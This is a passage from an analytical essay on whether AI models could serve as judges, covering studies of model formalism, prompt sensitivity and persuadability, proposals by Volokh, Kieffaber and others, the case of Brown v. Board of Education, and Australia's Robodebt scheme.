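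Katz describes a related experiment on a research page, *AI and the Law*. When the other party was in genuine hardship, people holding a contractual right sometimes waived it or even shared the other party's loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

Models do much better when a standard requires only a conventional figure. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 26 models and 500 people. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal one. The questions included how many minutes a typical police traffic stop should take and how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers but varied less, and occasionally a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed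 rule.

The models also gave answers more favourable to the government and to companies than people did, and agreed more closely with white, male, older and better-educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more research before anyone relies on them. The questions gave almost no context and the models could reply only with a number, so the study is weak evidence of how a model would treat a particular tenant. If other studies confirm the lean towards the government, it would matter most in judicial review.

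### Five models and a profitable breach

A study of contract advice suggests that models are not all formalists of the same kind, and that it matters a great deal which one a court buys. A company has promised to supply one customer when another offers more money. If it could break the contract, compensate the first customer for everything he loses, and still make a profit, economists call the breach efficient. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes saw nothing wrong with this, because he thought the duty to keep a contract meant only that you must pay damages if you break it. But the philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks a deliberate breach wrongs the customer even when the damages cover his loss.

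*The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner) reports 158,388 decisions by five models on whether to break a contract. All five correctly identified about $2,001 as the point at which breach became profitable. But GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1, released in the same month as GPT-5, only 3.9% of the time.

Telling the models to act as the client's lawyer had different effects on how often they recommended a breach. Claude Opus 4.1's rate rose by 24.4 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 21, and GPT-5's stayed at 100%. A clause fixing the cost of a breach in advance made the models more likely to recommend one, by 8.9 points on average. Earlier experiments had found a similar effect in people.

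The models were advising one party rather than judging a dispute. Rizner also works for Filevine, the legal software company that published the underlying paper. Still, a judge who shared GPT-5's view of contracts and one who shared Claude's might well read a doubtful clause differently, or disagree about whether a party had acted in good faith. Rizner recommends that the parties to a contract consider naming a "model of record" in advance. A court could hardly leave that choice to the parties in every case, so its procurement department would end up choosing between Holmes's view of contracts and Shiffrin's when it chose a model.

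### Rewording the question

A perfect score on one accident case is also little evidence of how stable a model's answers are. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He reasoned that because models are trained on so much ordinary English, their answers might reflect how people use the word.

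*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 138 insurance disputes. The researchers worded the question about each dispute in nine ways, for example by writing "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or by asking whether the policy did *not* cover the loss. Slight changes like these could reverse a model's answer. At best, the models' answers correlated moderately with those of 1,338 people who had considered the same disputes. The study used GPT-4, from 2023, and fourteen models that anyone can download, and it measured the first word of each reply. A newer model that works through the policy before answering may be more consistent.

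This is compatible with Katz and Zamir's finding that models vary far less than people, because a model may give the same answer a hundred times to one wording and the opposite answer a hundred times to another. Claimants who represent themselves word their claims in many different ways, and a company that files thousands of claims a month could test wordings to find the one that wins most often.

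Models seem less consistent when they have to choose an amount. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Sierra Liu (2026) asked five models from 2025 to set compensation in a discrimination case. On average, they awarded about 1.5 to 3 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, and one version of GPT-5 gave awards ranging from $8 million to $35 million. Liu did the study at a high school and ran each version only ten times, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a model that ignores sympathy may still be influenced by other irrelevant facts.

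The quality of the lawyers may also influence a decision. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a fair hearing requires a judge who could be persuaded by either side. But a judge who always agrees with the better advocate is just as bad as one who never changes her mind, because the richer party can usually hire the better advocate. They took fifteen appeals on which American, English and Irish judges had disagreed, had stronger and weaker models write arguments for each side, and measured how far other models' decisions depended on who had written the argument. How persuadable a model appeared also depended on whether it was given arguments from one advocate or two opposing ones, so a company that tests its AI judge by arguing only one side won't learn how persuadable it is when both sides are argued.

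### A failed exam in Poland

The experiments with judges asked for a choice between two outcomes, but most of a judge's work is harder to grade. In 2025, the office that supports Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, arranged for language models to take the Chamber's entrance exam. Human candidates answer fifty multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik, a small Polish model. They gave the models a searchable database of Polish legal materials and tuned the system on five earlier exams.

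The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment. Karp and colleagues found invented material, wrong citations of legal provisions and weak arguments. They also had models mark the judgments, and the marks often differed from the official examiners' marks.

The assumption of repair covers invented material and wrong citations, but not weak arguments. Weak arguments are still a technical problem, though, and stronger models may already have fixed much of it. GPT-4.1 is also one of the two models that scored 50% on the accident case, so we can't assume that GPT-5 or a later model would fail the Polish exam too.

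### Are the judges' departures errors or equity?

A later model might pass every such exam and still be a formalist. It could cite each case correctly and accurately report that it gave the asthma attack no weight. Whether that would make it a better judge than the people in Spamann's experiments depends on how one views their departures from the law.

On one view, judges' departures from the law are errors. Legislators set damages caps, and voters can remove legislators who set them badly. If half the judges in a country quietly ignore a cap, an injured person's compensation depends on which judge she gets. Nobody can debate the departure either, because the judge will give some other reason for it. If she wrote "I preferred this defendant," an appeals court would overturn her decision.

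Posner and Saran lean toward the other view, that an apparent weakness in human judges is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have a bad moral or social result. People who write rules cannot foresee every situation. For example, a parking contract written for shoppers has no provision for asthma attacks.

I think it helps to ask whether a judge could openly give her reason for departing from the rule.

 

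A judge can accept "My son could not breathe" as a reason in a published judgment, and other courts can then decide whether to accept it too. In the war-crimes appeal, the judges' decisions varied with how likeable the defendant seemed, and no court would defend that as a reason to treat two people differently when they had done the same things. The accident case is less clear. Judges who favoured full compensation did so whichever side the materials made more sympathetic, which looks more like a general dislike of damages caps than a response to unusual hardship. South Dakota's standard might allow such a preference, but Wyoming's rule does not.

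Neither experiment is therefore good evidence of equity at work. The results don't count against it, though, because the judges did not face a case in which the rule plainly gave the wrong result. Katz and Zamir's vignettes are better evidence, because there the rule and the justice of the case conflicted by design, and people gave some weight to each. The vignettes still don't show that people strike the right balance.

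Defenders of judicial discretion sometimes overlook the risk of bias. Spamann and Klerman's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* begins its summary of the accident experiment with the old complaint that open-ended standards let judges decide in biased ways. A judge who is free to excuse the driver with the sick child is also free to excuse a driver who reminds her of her sister, and even she may find it hard to tell which reason swayed her.

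### Marking without an answer key

A decision can be called accurate only if there is a correct answer to compare it with. Under Wyoming's rule there is one, because anyone who knows where the accident happened can work out which law applies. In other cases the law allows more than one answer.

Eric Alston and William Lehr describe three such situations in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026). A case may be new, as when a driverless car parks itself and nobody is there to read the sign. The law may be imprecise, as when everyone agrees how much of the sign the tree covered but the notice standard does not settle whether that was too much. Or the judge may have to weigh things that have no common measure, such as a child's safety and a landowner's right to control his land.

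Alston and Lehr conclude that judgment in such cases cannot be reduced to computation, because it draws on values that people dispute and keep revising. The three situations show that no collection of past decisions contains the answer. But a human judge doesn't have the answer either, and still has to choose. So even if uncertainty prevents a machine from calculating the answer, that doesn't settle whether it should be allowed to make the choice.

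How often the law leaves judges a choice is disputed. *Law and Behavior*, a 2014 review in the Harvard Law Review, uses the term "indeterminacy thesis" for the claim that the law generally provides no clear answers and so does not constrain judges.

*Law and Behavior* attributes the idea to progressives of the 1930s, radical scholars of the 1980s and at least one conservative judge. If they are right, a score of 100% means little outside a few clear-cut cases. But most parking claims seem clear-cut. Whether a driver stayed for three hours is a question of fact, and a system that gets it wrong is inaccurate under any theory of law.

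For untidy cases, researchers have to measure something else. Agreement with human judges is a problematic measure for the fifteen appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, because the judges themselves split on them, and counting the majority as correct would mean marking every dissenting judge wrong. Katz proposes five measures: accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. These can conflict, since a judge who is sensitive to small differences between cases will look inconsistent to anyone who thinks those differences don't matter.

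Persuasive reasoning can also mislead. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people rate how comprehensively models reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 answers, those that predicted the court's decision correctly received almost the same average rating as those that didn't (a correlation of 0.08). The study is small, but in it, trusting the more thorough answers would have helped a reader little in finding the correct ones.

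Posner says of a case that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we ..." People could also argue about a machine's coin toss, but nobody would have to defend it. A thought experiment can avoid these difficulties by assuming a machine that decides as well as any judge, but a ministry that wants to buy one has to define "as well."

### Whether training could supply equity

Language models may still be capable of equity, even though Posner and Saran's prompts failed. A prompt only directs what a model has already learned, and training could change what it learns. The contract study also suggests that training matters, since companies that trained their models differently ended up with models that disagree about promises. Models already seem able to look past the wording of a rule. Suppose a household bans shoes to keep the floor clean, and a visitor walks in barefoot with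 filthy feet. People asked whether he broke the rule consider both its text and its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) argues from experiments of this kind that language models have mastered the concept of a rule too.

Choosing the training data is the harder problem. Posner thinks models are formalists because they learn from published opinions, which give the "official story" of how judges decide and leave out much of what influenced them. Developers could train a model to predict what judges actually do, and Katz and Zamir found that merely asking for such predictions made models a little less rigid. But a model trained on the war-crimes judges' decisions would learn to favour likeable defendants. Outcomes alone do not show whether a judge departed from the law out of equity or prejudice, so somebody would have to review the decisions and decide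 which departures were just.

Developers could instead ask people to rate decisions for fairness, but the result would depend on whom they asked. Or they could write principles for the model to follow, but then a company's employees would be deciding when the model should depart from the law. A legislature or a panel of judges could write the principles, though its members would have to agree on answers that judges now reach separately and often differently.

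Equity can also be prepared in advance only up to a point. Once a model reliably excuses parents in medical emergencies, the parking rule has a new exception that a formalist could apply. Equity is most needed in cases no one anticipated, for which there are few examples to learn from. A capable model might extend the principle sensibly to a new case, as a good judge does. To test this, researchers would have to show it cases unlike any in its training and ask people whether it was right to depart from the rule, and those people would disagree with one another.

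*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions a more modest arrangement, in which a rule or algorithm recommends the result and a human may override it when the data contain errors or the case is unusual. A human could then make an exception for the driver with the sick child, but only if somebody notices that her case is unusual. If a formalist machine sorts the claims, it may treat hers as an ordinary overstay.

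## The imagined country where a machine decides every case

When a legal question has no agreed correct answer, a court could still evaluate a machine by whether its arguments persuade people, as clients evaluate lawyers. Law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) used this idea to argue for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots*, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. He presents the argument as a thought experiment and accepts that people may never manage to write the software.

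### A blind competition

Volokh's test is a contest named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. Suppose ten human judges and a program write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel, perhaps of retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them and decides which are persuasive. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. It doesn't have to match the best, because no court can staff itself entirely with the best judges. The average depends on the post, so a program meant for the Supreme Court would have to compete with experienced appeal judges.

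Volokh imagines software taking on more legal work in stages until it acts as a judge. Few people would object to software that interprets for a witness once it makes no more mistakes than human interpreters do. Companies would happily use software that writes winning briefs, and courts could then adapt it to draft opinions for a judge to edit. To recommend a result as well, the software would write the best opinion it could for each possible outcome and pick the one most likely to persuade. Volokh asks why judges should keep checking the drafts if they find that they almost never change them. A law firm similarly stops reviewing each piece of an associate's work when it makes her a partner, because it has come to trust her judgment.

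Fact-finding needs a different test, because a persuasive account of who threw the first punch can be false. Volokh would give the contestants recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later.

On questions of law, Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness as the standard because experts disagree about what is correct. He doesn't count an evaluator's admiration for an opinion's craft if the opinion fails to convince her. But if it does persuade her, she has concluded that its result is right, and it would be odd for her to add that its author is a bad judge. People who want compassion from a court can tell the panel to look for it. The winner will then be the contestant whose decisions the panel finds most compassionate, whether or not that contestant feels anything.

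This is a good argument about how to compare opinions, but a weaker one for letting the winner decide every case. An opinion can persuade by leaving out awkward facts, so the panel would have to read the whole file and both sides' arguments. Even then, the small study of human rights cases suggested that careful readers can judge legal reasoning poorly. A program that picks the most defensible result may also favour results that are easy to justify in writing. In the parking claim, it is easier to write that the driver broke a clear rule than to explain why her son's asthma attack should matter.

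Two panels with different ideas about law might also choose different machines. Volokh accepts this, and expects politicians to choose among AI judges with rival philosophies much as they choose human judges now. He worries more about hackers, because one program might decide all the cases in a country and would be well worth corrupting. For questions of fact, he suggests having several independently written programs vote, which would also give some protection against a hidden fault in any one of them.

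Volokh's judge would not even have to meet the assumption of repair. It must give reasons that support its decision, but those reasons don't have to describe how it reached that decision. Volokh points out that human judges often can't say with confidence why they believed a witness.

### A republic with one judge

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025), Jack Kieffaber went further and argued that textualist lawyers are already committed to wanting the machine. Textualists hold that judges should apply only the words of the law, whatever the legislators hoped to achieve and however unfair the result. Kieffaber starts from Judge Newsom's use of chatbots in the trampoline case.

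Kieffaber imagines a new democratic republic in 2030. Human legislators write its statutes, and a state-sponsored language model called Judge.AI applies them to the facts submitted to it. Citizens can also ask Judge.AI whether something they are thinking of doing would be legal. If they go ahead and someone prosecutes them, it must give the same answer. Kieffaber asks readers to assume that the machine is neutral and reads words with perfect accuracy, which is a much stronger assumption than the assumption of repair. He argues that a consistent textualist has to call this country a utopia rather than a dystopia.

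His first premise is that textualists ultimately want only predictability from law. They usually give other reasons too, such as democracy and loyalty to the Constitution, and Kieffaber tries to rule each out. A majority can vote for anything, including the end of its own freedom, so he thinks the point of democracy can be neither freedom nor goodness, which leaves only predictability. Loyalty to the US Constitution is irrelevant in a country that has a different one. If a textualist wants only predictability from a judge, she has no grounds for preferring a human, even if Judge.AI lacks wisdom or mercy.

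The second premise is that Judge.AI would be more predictable than any human judiciary. Kieffaber blames unpredictable law on bias, error and words with no definite meaning, such as "reasonable" and "cruel". Judge.AI is free of bias and error by assumption. Where a word has no definite meaning, he says, the machine could flip a coin, because citizens could find out the result beforehand. On this account, no sensible person would end up in court, and the country would need no lawyers.

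The coin exposes a problem with the first premise. Kieffaber claims that Judge.AI could decide every case by coin toss and still serve the public will better than today's courts, as long as it announced each result in advance and kept to it. Such a judge would be perfectly predictable but would ignore the statutes entirely. A textualist would object, so she must care about something besides predictability, presumably that the enacted text should decide the case. Kieffaber could reply that the legislature may reverse any toss it dislikes. But that reply assumes it matters that elected people have the last word, which has no value of its own if the first premise is right.

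The second premise is sounder, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The driver could ask Judge.AI whether she may park for three hours. She could hardly ask about an asthma attack that hasn't happened yet, and no advance answer could settle whether a tree was hiding the sign. In many trials the parties disagree only about the facts. A tax adviser, meanwhile, could submit ten thousand versions of a scheme until Judge.AI ruled one legal. Legislatures sometimes write vague standards partly to prevent this.

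Kieffaber also thinks a language model would be very hard to rig, but in Katz and Zamir's experiments, changing the instructions was enough to make a model decide by justice instead of law. He says moral objections to Judge.AI should not concern a textualist. Readers who share those objections can accept his whole argument and treat it as a reason to give up textualism.

### The Martian and the syntax monster

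In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) grants that a machine's decisions might be indistinguishable from a human judge's, but still rejects the machine as a judge.

He imagines two judges. A Martian knows where every particle in the universe is and how it will move, so it can calculate which ink marks a human judge would have left on the page. A "syntax monster" predicts the same marks from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Both produce, word for word, the judgment the human would have written. Suppose the judgment orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can tell him only about particles and the monster only about patterns of words, so neither can tell him why he *ought* to pay. A human judge would do no better if she explained a harsh sentence by saying that she had missed lunch. She might well be right about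 the cause, but she wouldn't be offering a justification.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that a judge's reasons may be bad, but they must still be the kind of reasons that could justify a decision. He thinks any desirable legal system expects judges to reach the right result for the right reasons. We don't expect this of an economist who forecasts markets. If the monster took over her forecasts, nobody would miss her rationale, because she was working from correlations too. He limits the argument to systems that work by correlation, or perhaps by causal inference, and he takes these to include today's AI and whatever develops from it.

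The argument may also imply that human judges have no reasons for their decisions. A Martian could describe a judge as a mass of neurons, each firing because others fired, and none understanding anything about contracts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi can partly answer this objection, because he stipulates that the monster can only predict syntax rather than inferring its lack of reasons from a syntactic description of it. But a stipulation can't establish what a real system does. Language models do learn from correlations, but people also learn much of their sense of fairness by imitation and correction, and we don't usually conclude that they have no reasons for what they do.

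Much of the objection is technical, because a machine that gave its true reasons would answer it. Suppose the driver loses and asks why. If the true reason is that her letter resembled letters from people who had lost, Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right that she has received no justification. But the machine's explanation might be that the sign was visible from her parking space, that the law required no more, and that she would have won if the tree had covered it. If the court then reran the case with the sign covered and she won, the legal reason would have made the difference, and it is the kind of reason Tom was asking for.

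Volokh discusses a deeper objection, from Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, that a machine cannot truly follow a rule because it attaches no moral weight to the rule and never grew up among people who live by it. In reply, he compares Judge Hal, which is programmed with the rules of law, with Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If Robby's opinions persuade the panel more often, Volokh would appoint Robby, even though it closely resembles the syntax monster.

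Appeal courts already come close to Volokh's position, since they mostly ask only whether the stated reasons are sufficient. But even Volokh would condemn a judge who admitted that she had ruled as she did to get re-elected, and a well-argued opinion would hardly excuse her. A repaired machine would not cheat the losing party in this way, because its stated reasons would be its real ones. Whether it would still wrong that party by having no commitment to the rule it applies is a question of principle that testing its decisions could not answer.

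### The legal singularity

So far the law itself has not changed. In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie look forward to a legal order in which computers can give an instant and just answer to practically any legal question. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), a Cambridge working paper that argues against the book, reconstructs their argument as follows. Legal uncertainty causes injustice, because powerful people exploit it and ordinary people can't afford advice about it. Removing it would therefore make the law fairer, and software can remove it, since models already predict some kinds of case well. Aidid and Alarie's own models predict with over 90% accuracy how American courts will apply the economic substance doctrine, which lets courts disregard a transaction that has no real purpose except saving tax.

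Markou agrees that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but thinks that uncertainty is also how law adapts. When a new kind of case comes up, nobody knows whether an old category covers it, and arguing about that changes the category. He compares appeals to training a neural network, where engineers feed the network's errors back so that it makes fewer of them. A model can learn the backward-looking part of legal reasoning from old cases. But courts also apply legal language to situations no earlier case considered, and sometimes break with a precedent while applying it. Markou argues that doing the first task well is no evidence that a model can do the second. The accuracy figure fits his view, since a model could predict nine tax cases in ten and still miss the few that change the doctrine.

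Markou reports that Aidid and Alarie answer such critics by saying that courts are experimenting on people whose "life, liberty or property" is at stake. A landmark case does clarify the law for everyone else while the loser bears the harm. Markou responds that computers would move the judge's discretion rather than end it. It would pass to the people who choose the training data, set the thresholds and handle the exceptions, and ordinary people have even less access to those decisions than to a courtroom.

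Markou's boldest claim is that the result would no longer be law. He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law as a system that continually reproduces itself out of its own decisions. Markou argues that the singularity would keep the vocabulary of rules and reasons but replace that process with constant measurement and adjustment. A driver who wants to know whether she owes £85 may not care whether scholars call the system law. She has more reason to care about what Markou calls "structured friction", the time and argument that allow people to contest a rule and get it revised. But some friction is merely waste, such as the months a small claim waits for trial, when nobody is revising any law.

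### *Brown v. Board of Education* before a machine

Suppose an earlier court has held that car parks must light their signs at night. The judge in the parking claim can extend this decision by reasoning that a sign behind a tree is as hard to read as one in the dark. Or she can distinguish it by finding a relevant difference, perhaps that the driver could have walked round the tree. If the decision binds her, she can't reject it. A higher court can overrule it, and lower courts must then follow the new decision.

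The best-known American example of overruling concerns racial segregation. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court allowed Louisiana to require separate railway carriages for black and white passengers, on the theory that separate could still be equal. Courts later applied this reasoning to schools. From 1938 the justices began to examine more closely whether separate facilities were equal, and in 1950 they ordered the University of Texas to admit a black student to its law school because the state's separate law school for black students could not match it, even in reputation. When black families in Topeka, Kansas, challenged segregated primary schools, the lower court found that segregation harmed their children but felt bound by *Plessy* and ruled against them. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), holding unanimously that separate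 public schools are unequal by their nature.

A program trained in 1953 to predict such cases would have learned that courts usually uphold segregation if the schools look about equal. It would have correctly predicted the lower court's ruling in Kansas. It might also have detected the trend since 1938 and forecast that *Plessy* would fall. But a forecast that judges will overrule a case is not a reason to overrule it. Judges need a separate reason, and once the program has replaced them, it can only predict its own future decisions.

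A language model could instead be told to decide the case itself. Today's models could write a good opinion against segregation, but they were trained on *Brown* and seventy years of commentary on it, so a fair test would need a model trained only on text from before May 1954. If it behaved like the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments, it would follow *Plessy* when told to apply the law. When told to do justice, it might reject segregation, or it might repeat what most newspapers and textbooks of the time said about race.

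Another difficulty is applying a decision that overturns earlier law. *Brown* changed the law for every segregated school district at once, but Markou quotes the researcher Reuben Binns, who observes that in machine learning a new case "adds to, but does not overrule" what the model has learned from the old ones. This is a weakness in a program that predicts from thousands of past cases. It matters less for a language model that looks up the law, because a court could add *Brown* to the database with a note that it overrules *Plessy*, and the model could apply it that afternoon. A machine could probably follow a change in the law quite well, but it is less clear that it should make the change.

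Volokh would let the machine try to develop the law. He notes that judges agree more than the public supposes, since at most two of the nine justices dissent in over two-thirds of the Supreme Court's decisions. A panel could therefore assess most opinions that develop the law as it assesses any others. It could rerun the contest every three years and replace the machine as values changed, and giving evaluators long, staggered terms would keep a passing panic from remaking the constitution. He admits that the evaluators cannot reliably predict the effects of a new legal rule, but neither can judges. For the most divisive questions, he would allow an all-human council to review the machine's decisions. Such a council would surely have reviewed *Brown*, but it would have left the machine to decide Mr Beavis's parking charge and, with it, the English law on contractual penalties.

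### Leaving change to the legislature

Kieffaber would take the job away from judges altogether. All law in his republic is statute, and citizens who dislike a result ask the legislature to amend the law. He likens this to the civil law systems of continental Europe, although courts there do more than he suggests. French judges, for example, built much of their country's accident law on a few short articles of the Civil Code.

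There are good reasons to leave changes in the law to legislators. They can hear from everyone a rule affects, whereas a court hears mainly from the parties to a case. They can also change the law for the future only, so that nobody loses a case under a rule that didn't exist when they acted. In Kieffaber's republic, legislators could even learn from the questions people put to Judge.AI where a statute was going wrong before it hurt anyone, though the state would also learn what its citizens were thinking of doing.

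But legislatures are often slow to deal with small problems. The British Parliament passed an Act in 2019 providing for a code of practice for private car parks, and ministers published the code in 2022 but withdrew it a few months later. The county courts still had to decide parking claims.

A more serious difficulty is that some people cannot win a vote. Legislatures had written the segregation laws, and the southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting. Judge.AI would have helped the Topeka families if the constitutional promise of "equal protection of the laws" plainly forbade separate schools. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether the words alone do so, and where the words don't settle a question, Kieffaber would accept a coin flip. If the flip had gone against the families, they could have looked up the result in advance, but their only remedy would have been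 to petition the kind of legislature that had segregated their children.

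## Australia's Robodebt scheme: automated decisions with nobody answerable

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments. The software did some of a court's work, since it calculated what somebody had earned, applied a formula and produced a debt. Kieffaber's imaginary judge applies every statute exactly as the legislature wrote it, but Robodebt's formula did not match the statute.

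Robodebt did not have two familiar defects of AI systems. The software could not invent sources because it cited none, and its arithmetic was simple enough to check by hand.

### Averaging a year's pay

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, Beach (2026) explains that the department instead spread a person's income from tax office records evenly over the period and compared this average with what the person had reported each fortnight.

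Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. That average makes it look as if she hid A$13,000 of earnings while on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a simplified rate), the department appears to have overpaid her by A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in all, even though she owes nothing.

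Averaging works for people whose pay never changes but fails for casual workers, seasonal workers and anyone who loses a job, who are also the people most likely to need a benefit for part of a year. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what is easy to quantify, and that this changes the decision itself. Here the law required the department to use what the woman earned in each fortnight, but the department used her average because it had the figures to calculate that.

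The tax figure was genuine and the software divided it as officials intended, though the A$1,000 could be called a fabrication, since she never earned it in those fortnights. The department could have been more open. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the underlying rules for experts to examine. Still, people who saw the calculation could understand it, and some rejected it as early as 2017.

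Once the software found a discrepancy, the recipient had to explain it. If she did not send enough information, the department determined that she owed money and could take it from her future benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. Normally whoever claims a debt has to prove it, but the department had not proved these debts. Robodebt reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, so some people needed payslips at least five years old to show that they owed nothing.

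The parking driver who ignores a claim also loses by default, but a court issues that judgment, whereas under Robodebt the creditor made the decision. The driver can ask the court to set the judgment aside.

### Warnings that changed nothing

According to Beach, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people did owe money. When officials recalculated certain debts from actual earnings, the amount owed was at least as much as the government had already collected. But the government has admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any debt that rested on averaging alone. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

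In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. In February 2015, two ministers received a memorandum saying the plan would need a change in the law. By early March, officials had prepared a proposal for Cabinet that said the plan needed no new legislation, did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the way income was assessed would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison rejected the criticism.

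People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could review a government decision afresh and replace it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled against averaging, and similar decisions followed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes these decisions as numerous but gives no count. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's upper tier, which would have made the cases public. Instead, it accepted each loss, kept using averaging and went on collecting other debts. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

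The scheme collapsed only when the dispute reached a court whose ruling on the law the government could not ignore. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government conceded the case, which concerned one woman's debt. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Morrison apologised, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator.

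Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, had expected to investigate how averaging, a "patently unreliable methodology", became part of a government scheme. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public. Her report concluded that the scheme was clearly unfair and probably illegal by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before it ended.

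A first class action had brought the victims about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that their lawyers had not seen, and the victims added a claim of misfeasance in public office. To win it, they would have had to prove that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that those officials knew of or disregarded the likely harm. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement for a further A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for it. The lead claimant, Katherine Prygodicz, had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000.

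Many claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, while those who want more must submit evidence of their losses. The government will fund the payments with public money, and the administrators expect to finish paying in July 2028. Because the parties settled, the court never decided whether any of the five senior officials accused of misfeasance had committed it.

### The same mistake 500 times

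Human officials might have made as many mistakes as the software, but not the same ones. Suppose the department checks 10,000 people, 500 of whom had uneven earnings. If a hundred officials check 100 people each and get 5% of the cases wrong, each for different reasons, they make 500 mistakes, about 25 of which affect people with uneven earnings. A program that averages everyone's income is just as accurate overall, but all 500 of its mistakes affect people with uneven earnings.

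The difference grows on appeal. Officials share training and prejudices, so a second official might repeat the first one's mistake half the time. If all 500 people with wrong decisions appealed, 250 errors would then remain, compared with all 500 if another copy of the program heard the appeals.

Mistakes are also easier to notice when they differ from case to case. If one official finds that a seasonal worker owes money and another finds that the worker's colleague owes nothing, a supervisor has reason to ask who is right. A program that treats all seasonal workers alike produces no such discrepancy, and its consistency may look like fairness.

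But a single error is easier to correct once somebody in authority acknowledges it. The government could cancel all the averaged debts at once because it knew which method had produced them. A hundred officials' separate mistakes would take longer to correct, because somebody would first have to find them.

Employing humans would not have been enough to prevent Robodebt. A thousand clerks ordered to average incomes by hand would have produced the same false debts more slowly. Carney reached a different result because he did not have to follow the department's instructions. Judges also decide independently, so their errors differ, and a court that required them to accept a program's recommendations would lose much of this protection.

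### *Phillips v. Parlade*

A person whose name is on a decision may not have to answer for it. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer who represented himself, sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada family court judge, claiming that she had used AI to decide motions in his case. American judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts. Phillips tried to avoid that immunity by alleging that Parlade had "relied wholly on artificial intelligence", without any human thought, and that her ruling was therefore not a judicial act (Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*).

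On August 12, 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro permanently dismissed the lawsuit. She held that Parlade was immune because deciding the motions was a judicial act performed in her official capacity. Navarro did not find that Parlade had used AI, and did not need to, because Parlade would have been immune even if Phillips was right. FindLaw describes the ruling as narrow. It protects a judge from being sued but does not establish that she may let AI write her decisions.

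This immunity is much older than AI, and there are good reasons for it. If losing parties could sue judges for damages, a judge might favour whichever side seemed more likely to sue her. She is still answerable in other ways, because a higher court can reverse her decision, a disciplinary body can investigate her, and Nevada's voters can elect somebody else.

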